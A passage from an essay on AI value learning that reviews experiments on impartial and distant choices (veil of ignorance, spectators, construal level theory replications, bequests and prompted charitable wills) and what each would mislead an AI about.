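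In the harvesting game, the two rules recommend different things. Producing the most trees means helping players who already have more, so a participant must give up either the larger total or the better minimum. The dilemmas of Huang and colleagues could not have revealed a preference for the worst-off over the greater good, even if every participant had one. (Real objections to pushing, such as that it uses a person's body to save others, concern the act and not the distribution of outcomes.)

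The procedures also differ. Huang and colleagues gave people exact odds and asked them to choose selfishly, which comes close to teaching Harsanyi's argument. Weidinger and colleagues described principles in words and put the participants' own bonus at risk. Participants in Huang's experiments made their final judgment after imagining themselves behind the veil, and it would not affect them personally, so their donation was a choice for strangers.

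This makes it harder to use the exercise to measure people's values. Someone who rejects pushing before the exercise and accepts it afterwards may have discovered what they already valued, or a persuasive argument may have changed their mind. An AI that recorded only the second answer would have to make the normative assumption that judgments reached through this argument are better evidence of what the person values.

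People also like combinations of the two rules when these are available. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who had 34 groups of five students rank principles for distributing income. The students practised for four rounds with real money, with a random draw assigning each of them to an income class, and then each group had to agree unanimously on one principle. Weidinger and colleagues report that this line of research found support for raising the total while guaranteeing a minimum. Someone with this view might reject policy A because it leaves a person with 1, but would prefer payoffs of 10, 10 and 4 to policy B. In the harvesting game, that person would have had to choose a principle they only partly agreed with.

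*NormCoRe* repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents' judgments about fairness could differ from the human ones, and they changed with the underlying model and the language of the experiment. This makes AI agents a poor substitute for people in finding out what people value.

### Comparing the veil with outsiders

If the veil of ignorance and the spectator method both measure an impartial sense of fairness, they should produce the same choices in the same problem. Aguiar, Becker and Miller compared them in an experiment with 192 students at a German university.

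Three stakeholders started each round with unequal endowments that averaged 40 units of experimental money, and a decision-maker divided another 180 units among them. If they started with 0, 20 and 100, for example, giving them 100, 80 and 0 would leave everyone with 100. The veiled stakeholders made this decision without knowing which endowment was theirs. Two kinds of outsider made the same decision for a fixed fee. "Impartial spectators" held a low, medium or high endowment themselves, like the people they were deciding about, while "ideal observers" all held the same 40 units. The computer carried out one randomly chosen decision in each group.

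| Who decided | Decisions that left everyone equal |
|---|---|
| Veiled stakeholders | 57% |
| Spectators with an endowment position | 54% |
| Observers without one | 68% |

The observers also left less inequality overall. Average inequality, measured as the standard deviation of the final amounts, was 45 percent higher when veiled stakeholders decided and 68 percent higher when positioned spectators did.

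Risk may explain the veiled stakeholders' choices. The total was fixed at 300 units, so each stakeholder could expect 100 on average however it was divided. Equal shares removed the risk, and giving more to the highest position increased it. Stakeholders who described themselves as more willing to take risks left more inequality. Aguiar and colleagues found no significant such effect among the outsiders, who had nothing at stake.

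That contrast is weaker than it sounds. In their model of whether people departed from equality, the estimated effect of risk attitude was 0.17 for stakeholders, 0.14 for positioned spectators and 0.11 for observers. The estimates are similar, but the first comes from 156 people and the others from only 42 each. The experiment is good evidence that attitude to risk affects choices behind a veil, but it can't establish that outsiders' choices are unaffected by it.

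The positioned spectators were also biased towards stakeholders with the same endowment as their own. When they departed from equality, those with a low endowment gave the low-endowed stakeholder about 20 units more than the observers did. Spectators with a medium endowment gave 18 more to the medium position, and those with a high endowment gave 7 more to the high one. The statistical evidence for this favouritism is fairly clear for the low position and borderline for the other two. A random endowment seems to have been enough for some of them to side with people like themselves. None of them could profit from doing so, so an AI that checked only whether a chooser stood to gain would have accepted their answers as impartial.

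### When detachment has the opposite effect

Aguiar's results suggest that people become more egalitarian when they step outside a problem, provided they don't identify with anyone in it. Other experiments find that this effect depends on what people know.

Traub, Seidl and colleagues (2003), in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, asked people to evaluate income distributions in two roles, as imagined recipients of one of the incomes and as umpires with no income at stake. Some people knew the odds of each income and others did not. On average, people were more averse to inequality as umpires than as recipients when they knew the odds, and less averse when they did not.

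A plausible explanation is that people who know the odds will take a gamble for themselves that they would not impose on others, but when the odds are unknown, fear of the worst makes them more cautious with their own income than with somebody else's. The greater tolerance of inequality among Aguiar's veiled stakeholders fits this explanation, because they knew that each group had three positions, which is closer to knowing the odds. In the experiment by Traub and colleagues, expected utility described participants' choices well and maximin with Rawls's tie-break described them poorly, which favours Harsanyi's account of how people choose.

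According to Aguiar and colleagues, Amiel and co-authors (2009) also found that detachment favoured the rich. In a questionnaire about economic policies in an imaginary country, people were more willing to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich when they judged as detached observers than when they imagined living with the consequences. Being involved may have made people selfish, as the researchers believed, but it may also have made them take poverty more seriously. It is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether the detached observers judged more clearly or just cared less about the poor.

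### What the disagreement means for value learning

Most decisions in each of the three groups in Aguiar's experiment left everyone equal, so an AI could have learned the most common verdict from any of them. Relying on one group would have misled it about how much inequality people accept. The standard spectator experiment in the previous section would not settle this either, because it too uses only one way of removing the stake.

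A designer who treats one method as the measure of values must believe that the method has almost no elicitation bias. Choices behind the veil also reflect attitudes to risk, and a spectator who shares someone's position may side with them. Fully detached observers avoid both problems. They chose equality more often, but this is evidence of their accuracy only if we already know that people value equality that much. If detachment were enough to make observers the standard, Amiel's detached judges, who were more accepting of transfers to the rich, would have to count as accurate too.

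Averaging the methods would only mix caution with favouritism. It is more useful to measure the suspected bias separately, as Schildberg-Hörisch did. Suppose the woman splits 100 euros evenly between herself and a stranger before a coin toss decides who gets which share. She then divides 100 euros again under the same rules, except that the share she doesn't get goes to nobody. If she still chooses 50 and 50, caution is enough to explain both choices. If she now chooses 90 and 10, something about the stranger must have moved her towards an even split the first time.

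Some of the disagreement isn't error. If an AI is designing an income insurance scheme for the woman and her colleagues, it needs to know how much risk she is willing to bear, and a choice behind the veil is a sensible way to find out. That choice is a less suitable guide if the AI is distributing her donations among strangers, who never agreed to take the risks she would accept. When Traub and colleagues moved people from choosing for a group they belonged to into choosing for strangers, only about a quarter behaved the same way. Some of the others may have been inconsistent, but an AI that applied people's veiled choices to decisions about strangers would still often misjudge what those people would choose. On average, it would overestimate their dislike of inequality if they had chosen without knowing the odds, and underestimate it if they had known the odds.

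## Choices about the distant future

A vote on how much of a forest should still stand in 2300 is disinterested as long as the voters give up nothing for it today. Some psychologists would also trust the vote because the date is so distant. According to Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope's construal level theory, distance changes how people think in a way that should give their values more influence.

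According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space, likelihood or similarity to themselves. Abstract thought brings their general values to mind, and those values then guide their choices. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest is likely to think about well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is wondering what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

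*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) explains why people might think more abstractly about distant things. Abstract ideas apply across more times and places than concrete ones, so they are more useful for thinking about what is distant. For example, a request to "play a CD" makes sense only where people have CDs, but a request to "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. This change in thinking can then affect choices. In one experiment the paper describes, people rated how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns. When a campaign was unlikely to happen, they gave more weight to its appeal and less to its convenience.

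If this chain of reasoning is sound, distant choices would be very useful to a value learner. Suppose someone asks the woman from the earlier examples to lend her spare room to a refugee family. If the family would come next week, she thinks about the keys, the boxes on the bed and her sister's visit, but if they would come next year, she thinks about whether people in her position ought to help. An AI that wants to predict what she would think about refugees in a different situation could learn more from her answer about next year, because it depends less on practical details that don't apply elsewhere. If the question were about the year 2300, she would also have no personal stake in the answer.

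Even then, the AI would be making a normative assumption. If the woman cares more about her sister than about any general duty to strangers, the distant view leaves out something she values. *Near-Far Summary*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes people as more idealistic about distant things, and Hanson suspects that such ideals partly serve to impress others. But the question of which kind of thinking deserves more trust arises only if distance changes people's thinking at all, which is a factual matter.

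### From distance to abstraction

The usual way to measure abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists up to 25 everyday activities. For each activity, people choose between a description of how it is done and a more abstract description of why. For example, "locking a door" can be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The score is the number of times a person chooses the description of why.

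In 1998, Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these items to 32 people. Some imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others imagined doing them next year. The "next year" group chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect size of 0.92 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from that group would score higher for abstractness than a randomly chosen person from the "tomorrow" group about 74 times in 100. In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues found an effect size of 0.55 for distance in space, using 68 students in New York who imagined moving to a home either just outside their own city or just outside Los Angeles.

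Calderon and colleagues repeated both experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, and designed two similar ones for social distance and likelihood. Each person took part in only one of the four experiments. A positive number in the table means greater distance went with more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect | New effect | Plausible range |
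|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | A new home nearby, or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | Someone similar to oneself, or someone different | No suitable original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance of helping a friend move | No suitable original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, while people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. An effect size of 0.08 means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who imagined next year would score higher about 52 times in 100.

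The result for social distance seems to contradict the theory, but participants seem to have described people like themselves more flatteringly than people unlike themselves, and on this form the more flattering description is usually the abstract one. For example, "securing the house" sounds sensible, while "putting a key in the lock" sounds neutral. Calderon and colleagues asked separate groups of people to rate the descriptions, and these groups rated the abstract ones as clearly more positive. After the researchers adjusted for how positive the descriptions sounded, the social effect shrank from −0.27 to 0.006, while the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

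### What defenders of the theory say

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary published in response, argues that the replication failed because of how the researchers carried it out. It lists participants who were inattentive or answered in a language that was not their own, translations that changed the meaning of the materials, and versions of "near" and "distant" that were weak, confusing or mixed up with positive and negative feelings. It also objects that the checks of whether participants had felt the distance did not test what they had read. The commentary includes a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of distance in time.

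Calderon and colleagues collected data on several of these points. About 21 percent of the people in the time experiment could not say afterwards when the activities they had imagined were supposed to take place, but leaving them out did not change the estimate of 0.08. Even if a fifth of the participants had paid no attention and diluted the result, the effect among the rest would be about 0.10. Poor translations should have made the results differ between languages, but the researchers found no sign of that. The results also varied between laboratories by no more than chance would produce. Non-native speakers could still have been a problem, because they could have been scattered across many of the samples.

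The objection to the checks is stronger. To avoid influencing people's answers, the researchers had each participant rate the distance used in an experiment he or she had not taken part in. The ratings show that people think of next year as much further away than tomorrow, but not that anyone had next year in mind while choosing between descriptions of brushing teeth, which is much the same activity in any year.

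The form can detect abstract thinking, since scores rose by 1.42 standard deviations in an earlier test where people were told directly to think more abstractly. But it covers only purposes and means, while according to the theory people also sort distant things into broader categories and attend more to the whole than to its parts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention a newer version of the form that may be more sensitive to distance in time.

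These objections could explain why an effect shrank somewhat, but a drop from 0.92 to 0.08 is much harder to explain this way. Both sides now have some evidence that distance in time makes thought more abstract, so they disagree largely about how much and under what conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the replication, recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates rather than declaring that they have succeeded or failed. That is good advice for psychologists, but someone building a value learner has to decide now whether the effect is large enough to rely on.

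### Why the earlier evidence looked strong

The theory had seemed very well supported. Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction and on the judgments and choices that are supposed to follow from it. The effects appeared across different research groups and settings.

A meta-analysis like this one will overestimate an effect if researchers mostly publish experiments that worked. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with a method that tries to correct for this, and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. According to Calderon and colleagues, Maier's team also found far more positive results in the literature than experiments of that size should have produced.

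*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* disputes the method of correction, arguing that it pulls estimates towards zero twice, first through its starting assumptions about the likely size of an effect, and again by averaging in a model with no effect. If that is right, the 2024 estimate could be near zero even if distance had a modest effect.

The new experiments avoid this dispute because the researchers fixed their main analysis in advance and reported every laboratory's results. They also help explain the older literature. The typical earlier experiment had about 70 participants. If the true effect of time is 0.08, an experiment that small would detect it only about one time in twenty, barely more often than chance would produce a positive result if there were no effect. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 5,000 people. Such a small study that did report a significant effect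 must have greatly overestimated it.

The experiments compared tomorrow with next year, and Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the gap in time influenced the results. A gap of three centuries might change people's thinking more than a gap of one year does, but the effect is too small to justify assuming so. Also, people who imagine brushing their teeth next year are imagining something they will do, whereas they will be dead by 2300.

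### From abstraction to values

The multilab study measured only whether distance makes people's descriptions more abstract, not whether abstract thinking makes values more prominent or whether those values change people's choices. Those claims could still be true, but a small effect of distance on abstraction limits how much distance can change choices by this route. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra abstraction moves a choice by half a standard deviation, a strong effect. A year's delay would then move the choice by 0.46 standard deviations under the original estimate of 0.92, but by only 0.04 under the new estimate of 0.08. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask how such a small change in thinking could have produced the large changes in judgment that earlier studies reported.

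The best-known test involving values is *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (2008), by Eyal, Liberman and Trope. They gave people short stories in which somebody breaks a moral rule in circumstances that make the act less harmful. In one, a brother and sister have sex, but they use contraception and agree to do it only once. If people give more weight to principles and less to details when an event is further away, they should condemn the couple more harshly when the event will happen next year than when it will happen tomorrow, because the contraception will matter less to them. Eyal and colleagues found this pattern. They also found that people judged good deeds done for partly selfish reasons to be more virtuous when the deeds were further in the future.

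Han Gong and Douglas Medin then tried to produce the same effect without using distance. They had American students answer a series of questions about health before judging similar stories. Some students explained why they would want to stay healthy, then why they would want that, and so on toward more general goals. Others explained how they would stay healthy, in increasingly concrete steps. The "why" questions were expected to put students in an abstract frame of mind and make them harsher, but the students who answered "how" questions condemned the acts more. When Gong and Medin repeated one of the original experiments on distance in time, they also found the opposite of the original result.

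Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the matter in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. Both groups supplied their materials and data. Žeželj and Jokić ran four experiments with psychology students in Belgrade, then combined the results with the earlier ones.

| What differed between the groups | What the theory predicts | Result in Belgrade | Result in the combined data |
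|---|---|---|---|
| Bad deeds next year or tomorrow | Harsher for next year | No clear difference | No clear difference (210 people) |
| Bad deeds from someone else's viewpoint or one's own | Harsher from someone else's | Harsher from someone else's | Harsher from someone else's (145 people) |
| Good deeds next year or tomorrow | More virtuous next year | No clear difference | No clear difference (131 people) |
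| "Why" or "how" questions beforehand | Harsher after "why" | Harsher after "how" | Harsher after "how" (163 people) |

Distance in time, the kind of distance that matters most for questions about the future, had no consistent effect. In the first experiment, the Israeli students were harsher about next year, the American students were harsher about tomorrow, and the Serbian students showed almost no difference.

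The result for social distance supports the theory better, but the instructions allow another explanation. People in the distant group thought of a specific person they knew and judged the acts from a third-person viewpoint. If they tried to guess what that person would say, their harsher ratings may show only that people expect others to be stricter than they are. An AI could not learn the woman's own values from her guess about what her neighbour would think.

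The reversed result for "why" questions is probably the most awkward for the proposal, because three research groups found much the same thing. In a comment published alongside a reply by Gong and Medin, Eyal, Liberman and Trope suggested that the result occurs because asking why the siblings slept together brings to mind excuses, such as "because they loved each other". In a new study with 83 students, those who considered why the characters had acted reported thinking less about the moral rule and more about the circumstances than those who considered how. Žeželj and Jokić tried the same with good deeds and found differences in the expected direction, but these were too small to rule out chance.

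The explanation is plausible and may save the theory, but it makes the theory less useful for learning values. In most of the research, asking "why" is meant to make people think abstractly and so bring their values to mind. If it sometimes brings excuses to mind instead, an AI cannot assume that a more abstract question will get a more principled answer. It would have to find out what each question made people think about.

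Gong and Medin point out that other researchers have found that distance affects moral judgment. Agerström and Björklund found that people judged a failure to help others more harshly when it was set in the distant future. Joris Lammers found that distance made people judge others more harshly but themselves more leniently. Lammers's finding is a problem even if it holds up, because an AI that treated both judgments as a person's real values would learn one moral standard for that person and a stricter one for everybody else.

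A broader check on the theory gives little reason to expect its other effects to hold up better. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals, for a total of 6,513 people. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. So far, construal level theory gives an AI designer very little reason to trust distant choices more than near ones.

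### Choices that take effect later

*Future Lock-In* (Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) distinguishes what people feel they should do, such as saving more or using less petrol, from what they want to do. In four experiments on choices about donations, public policy and self-improvement, people were more likely to choose what they felt they should do when the choice would take effect in the distant future. Rogers and Bazerman attributed part of this effect to more abstract thinking. That explanation now looks doubtful, but the pattern in the choices does not depend on it.

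Anna Breman tested the idea on real donors in two field experiments, which she reports in *Give More Tomorrow* (2011). Charities asked people who already gave every month to increase their payments. They asked some donors to start the increase immediately and others to start it later, and those who could start later agreed to larger increases. These choices are better evidence than opinions about the future because they involved the donors' own money. But monthly payments continue until the donor stops them, so some of the extra money may come from inertia.

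Delay makes the cost of giving feel smaller, which could explain the donors' generosity without any change in their values. In the earlier formula, the woman keeps 70 euros, 20 more than she thinks fair, when w, the pull of her own stake, is 2. If money that arrives next year attracts her only 70 percent as much as money today, w falls to 1.4 and she keeps 64. She keeps less because she wants next year's money less, although she is no more committed to fairness than before.

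The two explanations lead to different predictions about a spectator. If delay works only by shrinking the stake, it should not affect how the woman divides money between two strangers, because she has no stake to shrink. If delay makes her values more prominent, her division might change even then. A researcher could ask some spectators to divide money that strangers will receive tomorrow and others to divide money that strangers will receive in a year. A difference between the groups would at least show that delay can affect choices without changing the chooser's own stake.

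The effect of delay on giving can also depend on when the giver gets the reward. Suppose a charity asks the woman for 20 euros, and giving is worth 16 to her. Paying today feels like a cost of 20, while paying in two months feels like a cost of 14. If she gets the full value of giving when she agrees, she refuses to pay today, since 16 is less than 20, but agrees to pay in two months, since 16 is more than 14. If the value comes only with the payment and shrinks by the same proportion as the cost, a gift in two months is worth 11.2 to her now. That is less than 14, so she refuses both times and the delay does not make her more generous.

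There are two different reasons it might not. The 16 could be the pleasure of saying yes, or relief that the person asking has stopped. It could also be her concern for the people the charity helps, who will need the money just as much in two months. A sceptic about disinterested choices would suspect the first reason and a defender would hope for the second, but the woman's agreement is consistent with both.

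Her later actions can help to separate them. *The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021) studies promises that donors are free to break. Donors often break them, so it is puzzling that charities collect them. In the experiment, the option to pledge attracted a particular kind of donor, and thanking those who pledged made them significantly more likely to pay. Pledges can therefore be useful to a charity even if many are broken, because the charity learns whom to thank.

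A broken pledge gives an AI two conflicting choices to interpret. The woman promised 20 euros in March but kept the money in May. The AI could treat the promise as her real value and the refusal as weakness, or the promise as politeness and the refusal as what she really wanted. If a few words of thanks can change whether people pay, then some donors' refusals were not very firm either. Letting her choose in March between a promise she can break and one she can't would give better evidence. Choosing the binding promise would suggest that she expects to be tempted in May and does not want to give in. The choice would still not be disinterested, because she would be committing her own money.

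### A future the chooser will not see

A gift that starts in two months and a forest that must last until 2300 are both "future" choices, but they differ in what the chooser stands to lose. The donor will still be alive when the payment leaves her account. The voter has a stake in the forest only if she has to pay for it, as she would through a tax. If a government has already set the money aside and asks only whether to spend it on people in 2100 or people in 2300, she has no stake in the usual sense. This last kind of question resembles dividing money between two strangers, and it is the kind that the proposal needs. (She may still feel closer to 2100, when her grandchildren could be alive.)

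In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. The typical respondent treated saving one life today as equal to saving about 45 lives in a hundred years, a discount of nearly 4 percent a year. If an AI applied the same rate over three hundred years, it would value one life today as much as about 91,000 lives (45 × 45 × 45) at the end of that period. Few people would accept this if asked directly.

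Shane Frederick asked the question more directly, among other ways, in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003). When he asked people to compare one death next year with one death in a hundred years, many said that the two were equally bad. The apparent value of future lives varied enormously with how he asked. As with the tick box in the spectator experiment, the wording can affect the answers more than anything the researcher is trying to measure. A person who chooses the programme that saves lives today may also believe that medicine will find another way to save the others in the future. An AI would be wrong to read that forecast as a low regard for future people.

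In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured moral concern without referring to a particular programme, in four studies with 823 people in total. Participants felt less concern and obligation towards people further away in time, and were less willing to help them. This decline was smaller among participants who believed that the long-term future matters a great deal and among those with more vivid imaginations.

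These results fit badly with the hope that distance brings out impartial principles. If it did, people would care roughly as much about those living in 2300 as about those living in 2100, unless they held a principle that nearer people matter more. The finding about imagination may mean that people care more about the far future when they can picture it in the concrete detail that construal level theory associates with near things. But the finding is only a correlation, and people who already care about the future may spend more time picturing it.

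The decline also shows that people can favour those closer to them even when they gain nothing from it, as some of Aguiar's spectators did when they sided with people who shared their position. Some would defend this as a value. Many people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and some extend the idea to their own generation. Others would call it a failure of imagination that they would want an AI to correct. A researcher could show participants their own answers for 2100 and 2300 side by side, state that no later invention will save the people concerned, and ask which of these views they hold. A participant who still preferred to help the people of 2100 would give an AI a much clearer statement of her values than her choice of programme did.

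## Choices that take effect after death

A will looks like better evidence of a person's values than most answers to questions about the distant future, because it is binding and often includes the largest gift its author (the testator) ever makes. But testators will be dead when the money is given, so they never have to do without it, unlike donors who agree to give more next year.

That argument covers only part of what a bequest shows. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples dies with 300,000 euros and leaves it in equal shares to her three children. Her choice of heirs doesn't affect what she can spend. But the amount she leaves depends on every holiday she took or skipped, and she had a stake in each of those decisions. So at first sight, only the division is a disinterested choice.

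### Why people die with money

Economists have four main explanations for why people leave bequests. People may care how well their heirs will live, or they may like the thought of leaving something behind, whatever it does for the heirs. They may have saved for a longer life or a worse illness than they had. And they may hold on to money because children are more attentive to a parent who has some to leave.

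Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) developed the last of these in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*. In their model, a parent keeps her wealth in a form she can bequeath and makes each child's share depend on what that child does. They concluded that parents often use bequests to pay their heirs for services. If so, the woman has something to gain from her will after all. If she left 200,000 euros to her eldest daughter and 50,000 to each of the others, an AI should not infer that the eldest matters four times as much to her, because that daughter may have driven her to hospital every week for years.

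In *To Leave or Not to Leave*, Kopczuk and Lupton (2007) asked how many people want to leave money when they die. Michael Hurd had earlier assumed that only parents do. He found that parents ran down their savings faster than other people, which seemed to count against a strong bequest motive. Kopczuk and Lupton dropped his assumption and inferred who had the motive from people's spending, since someone who spends much less than she can afford probably wants to leave something. They used income and savings to calculate what about 1,575 single, retired Americans, nearly all in their seventies or older, had each spent between 1995 and 2000. They then compared this with what a model predicts for people with the same wealth, income and life expectancy.

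They estimate that about three-quarters of these people had a bequest motive and spent about 25 percent less because of it. Of every $100 the group owned, about $78 would be left as bequests. Roughly $41 of that was due to the motive, and the other $37 would have been left over anyway. Having children was only a weak sign of the motive.

The method can't distinguish a wish to leave money from other reasons for keeping it, such as status or fear of medical bills. Kopczuk and Lupton doubt that medical bills explain much, because people with private health insurance were no less likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive. They also looked for evidence that people wanted to help needy heirs or reward attentive ones. The results were mixed and could have been due to chance, so the case that people commonly use bequests as payment for attention is weaker than Bernheim and colleagues suggested.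 Kopczuk and Lupton think most people leave money for their own satisfaction.

A testator can't enjoy her money after she dies, but she may still gain something from her choice, because while alive she can enjoy the thought of where the money will go. If any impressive gift would please her as much, she wants to think well of herself, which gives her a personal stake in the choice. If she is pleased because her children will be secure, her pleasure depends on her already caring about them, and it would be odd to count it as evidence that her choice is self-interested.

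### Savings held for old age

Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living* that a strong wish to leave money and strong caution explain low spending in retirement equally well, so spending data alone cannot separate them. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, separates the two by also looking at insurance.

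A year in an American nursing home cost about $84,000 in 2010. A retiree who fears that bill and doesn't care about heirs should want insurance against it, because it would let her spend her savings. A retiree who wants to leave money to her heirs has less reason to buy insurance, because her savings will pay for care if she needs it and go to her heirs if she doesn't.

Lockwood simulated the choices of single retirees and compared them with survey data from 1998 to 2008, in which only 5.6 percent owned such insurance. With a bequest motive, the model predicted 4.3 percent. Without one, a version fitted to the savings of the typical retiree predicted 40 percent. To explain the figures by distrust of insurers instead, Lockwood had to assume a chance of more than 75 percent that the policy would vanish at about the worst possible time.

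The simulations also show that the size of an estate is weak evidence of its owner's wishes. The table gives results for a healthy woman of 67 with $200,000 in savings and an income of $20,000 a year, under three assumptions about what she wants.

| What she wants | Average bequest if uninsured | Average bequest if insured | Would she buy typical insurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave money, among other things | $51,600 | $43,000 | No |
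| The same, except that she doesn't care about leaving money | $40,400 | $28,200 | Yes |
| Not to leave money, but to be very safe | $103,600 | $34,700 | Yes |

Without insurance, the very cautious woman, who places no value on leaving a bequest, leaves twice as much as the woman who wants to leave money. An AI that treated large estates as evidence of devotion to heirs would wrongly conclude that the cautious woman was more devoted.

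Lockwood doesn't conclude that bequests are accidental. The very cautious woman would pay up to $97,700 for the chance to buy insurance that most real retirees turn down, so she is probably not typical. Of the other two, the woman who doesn't care about leaving money buys insurance and leaves $28,200, while the one who does care stays uninsured and leaves $51,600. The wish to leave money therefore accounts for about 45 percent of the larger bequest. Kopczuk and Lupton found 53 percent using a different method, though Lockwood's example covers only one kind of retiree.

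Someone may leave money that they saved purely out of caution, so the amount they leave is weak evidence of their values. How they divide it in their will is much better evidence, because they still chose who would receive the money, whatever their reason for saving it.

### Equal shares among children

Parents who cared only about how well their children live would usually leave more to the poorer ones. Take a mother with 100,000 euros and two children, one with savings of 90,000 and the other with 30,000. If she leaves 20,000 to the first and 80,000 to the second, each ends up with 110,000. Equal shares would leave them with 140,000 and 80,000.

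Mark Wilhelm tested this in *Bequest Behavior and the Effect of Heirs' Earnings* (1996) by linking American estate tax records to the income tax returns of the parents and their children. According to Sanders and Smith's *A warm glow in the after life* (2014), he found that differences in children's incomes did not affect how parents divided their estates. Sanders and Smith take this as a sign of strong norms about what is fair in a will. Estate tax records mostly cover wealthy families, where even the child with the lowest income may not be poor, so the finding may not hold where one child is in need.

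Equal division is also hard to explain if parents leave money in return for attention, since children rarely give equal amounts of it. Bernheim and colleagues' theory can still account for equal shares, because a parent whose threat works never has to carry it out. If all three children visit often enough, each gets a third. The AI would then see equal shares and no sign of a threat.

It is harder to say whether equal shares are a custom or a considered judgment. A parent may copy other families or accept a solicitor's usual arrangement. But she may also have decided, on reflection, that unequal shares would look like unequal love, or that a child who earned more shouldn't get less because of it. Any of these reasons could lead her to ignore her children's incomes, but they lead to different predictions about what else she would do. A parent who fears a quarrel might still help the poorer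 child through a secret payment, while one who believes in equal shares would not. If an AI can't observe behaviour that distinguishes these reasons, it should at least ask for the reason before it applies "equal shares" to, say, the woman's staff bonuses.

### How much goes to charity

Most British wills leave nothing to charity. According to a University of Bristol account of research, 15 percent of wills included a charitable gift in 2012 and 19 percent did in 2019. These gifts still add up to more than £3 billion a year. In the United States, charitable bequests came to an estimated $42.7 billion in 2023. James (2015), in *The Family Tribute in Charitable Bequest Giving*, notes that people are much less likely to give to charity in their wills than during their lives, and that family may matter more to them when they write a will.

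If having a stake were the main obstacle to generosity, we would expect the woman to give more to charity in her will than during her life. She gives up meals out and holidays to donate now, and she would give up nothing by leaving money in her will. But her children would then inherit less, and she may mind that more.

Wills are also a selective record, since only an estimated 37 percent of people who die in Britain leave one, according to the University of Bristol account. The law decides who inherits from everyone else, so an AI that treated the outcome as their choice would mistake legislators' values for theirs.

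### A question from the will-writer

In 2012, a British law firm, Co-operative Legal Services, let researchers change what its lawyers said to clients making wills by telephone. According to *Applying behavioural insights to charitable giving* (2013), by the Cabinet Office's Behavioural Insights Team, the trial was based on the idea that an appeal works best when people are already making a related decision.

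Before one trial of prompts for charitable gifts, lawyers didn't mention charity to clients making wills. During the trial, once a client had provided for family and friends, some lawyers asked, "Would you like to leave a charitable gift in your will?" Others used a stronger prompt, telling clients that many customers like to leave such a gift and then asking whether they were passionate about any causes. Remember Charity's *Gifts in Wills to charities treble in new “nudge” study* gives the best-known results: 5 percent of clients left something to charity with no prompt, 10 percent after the simple question and 15 percent after the stronger prompt.

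Sanders and Smith analysed 2,670 wills and adjusted for differences between clients and between lawyers. The increases in the table are in percentage points.

| Clients | Left a gift with no prompt | Increase after plain question | Increase after stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9% | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Without children | 6.7% | 16.1 | 30.8 |
| With children | 4.5% | 0.4 | 3.1 |

Nearly the whole effect came from people without children. The increases among parents were small enough to be chance.

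The comparison with no prompt is the weaker part of the study. The unprompted wills came from the preceding months, when the firm's clients were somewhat different, and an adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. The researchers randomized only the choice between the two prompts, and they did so among nine lawyers rather than individual clients. The published version, *Can simple prompts increase bequest giving* (Sanders and Smith, 2016), reports a more cautious main finding, that the social and emotional prompt raised the share of wills with a charitable gift by 50 percent.

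### Whether the question uncovered a value

Remember A Charity, a group of charities that promotes such gifts and helped run the trial, thinks people support leaving gifts to charity but forget about it when they make a will. Surveys seem to support this. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, 35 percent of people say they would be happy to leave a gift to charity, but only 6.3 percent do. On this view, the lawyer's question let people act on something they already valued, and wills made without the question were misleading evidence of people's values.

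Some of that gap seems to arise because the 6.3 percent includes people who leave no will. If everyone wrote one and gave as often as people with wills do now, the figure would be nearly 20 percent, still well short of 35 percent.

Forgetting can't fully explain the effect either. Before the call, the firm posted its clients a guide to making a will that listed a gift to charity among the things to consider, yet it still made a difference when a lawyer raised the idea aloud. A client may find it embarrassing to say no to a lawyer, much as a spectator may be embarrassed to type a zero. Some of the lawyers also worried that clients would take "many of our customers" to mean "most".

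The difference between parents and other clients fits both views. It seems to be good evidence for the first, since a question that worked merely by pressuring people should have worked on parents too. But people with no strong wishes about their money are also the easiest to persuade, and Sanders and Smith say only that parents have stronger preferences for other bequests.

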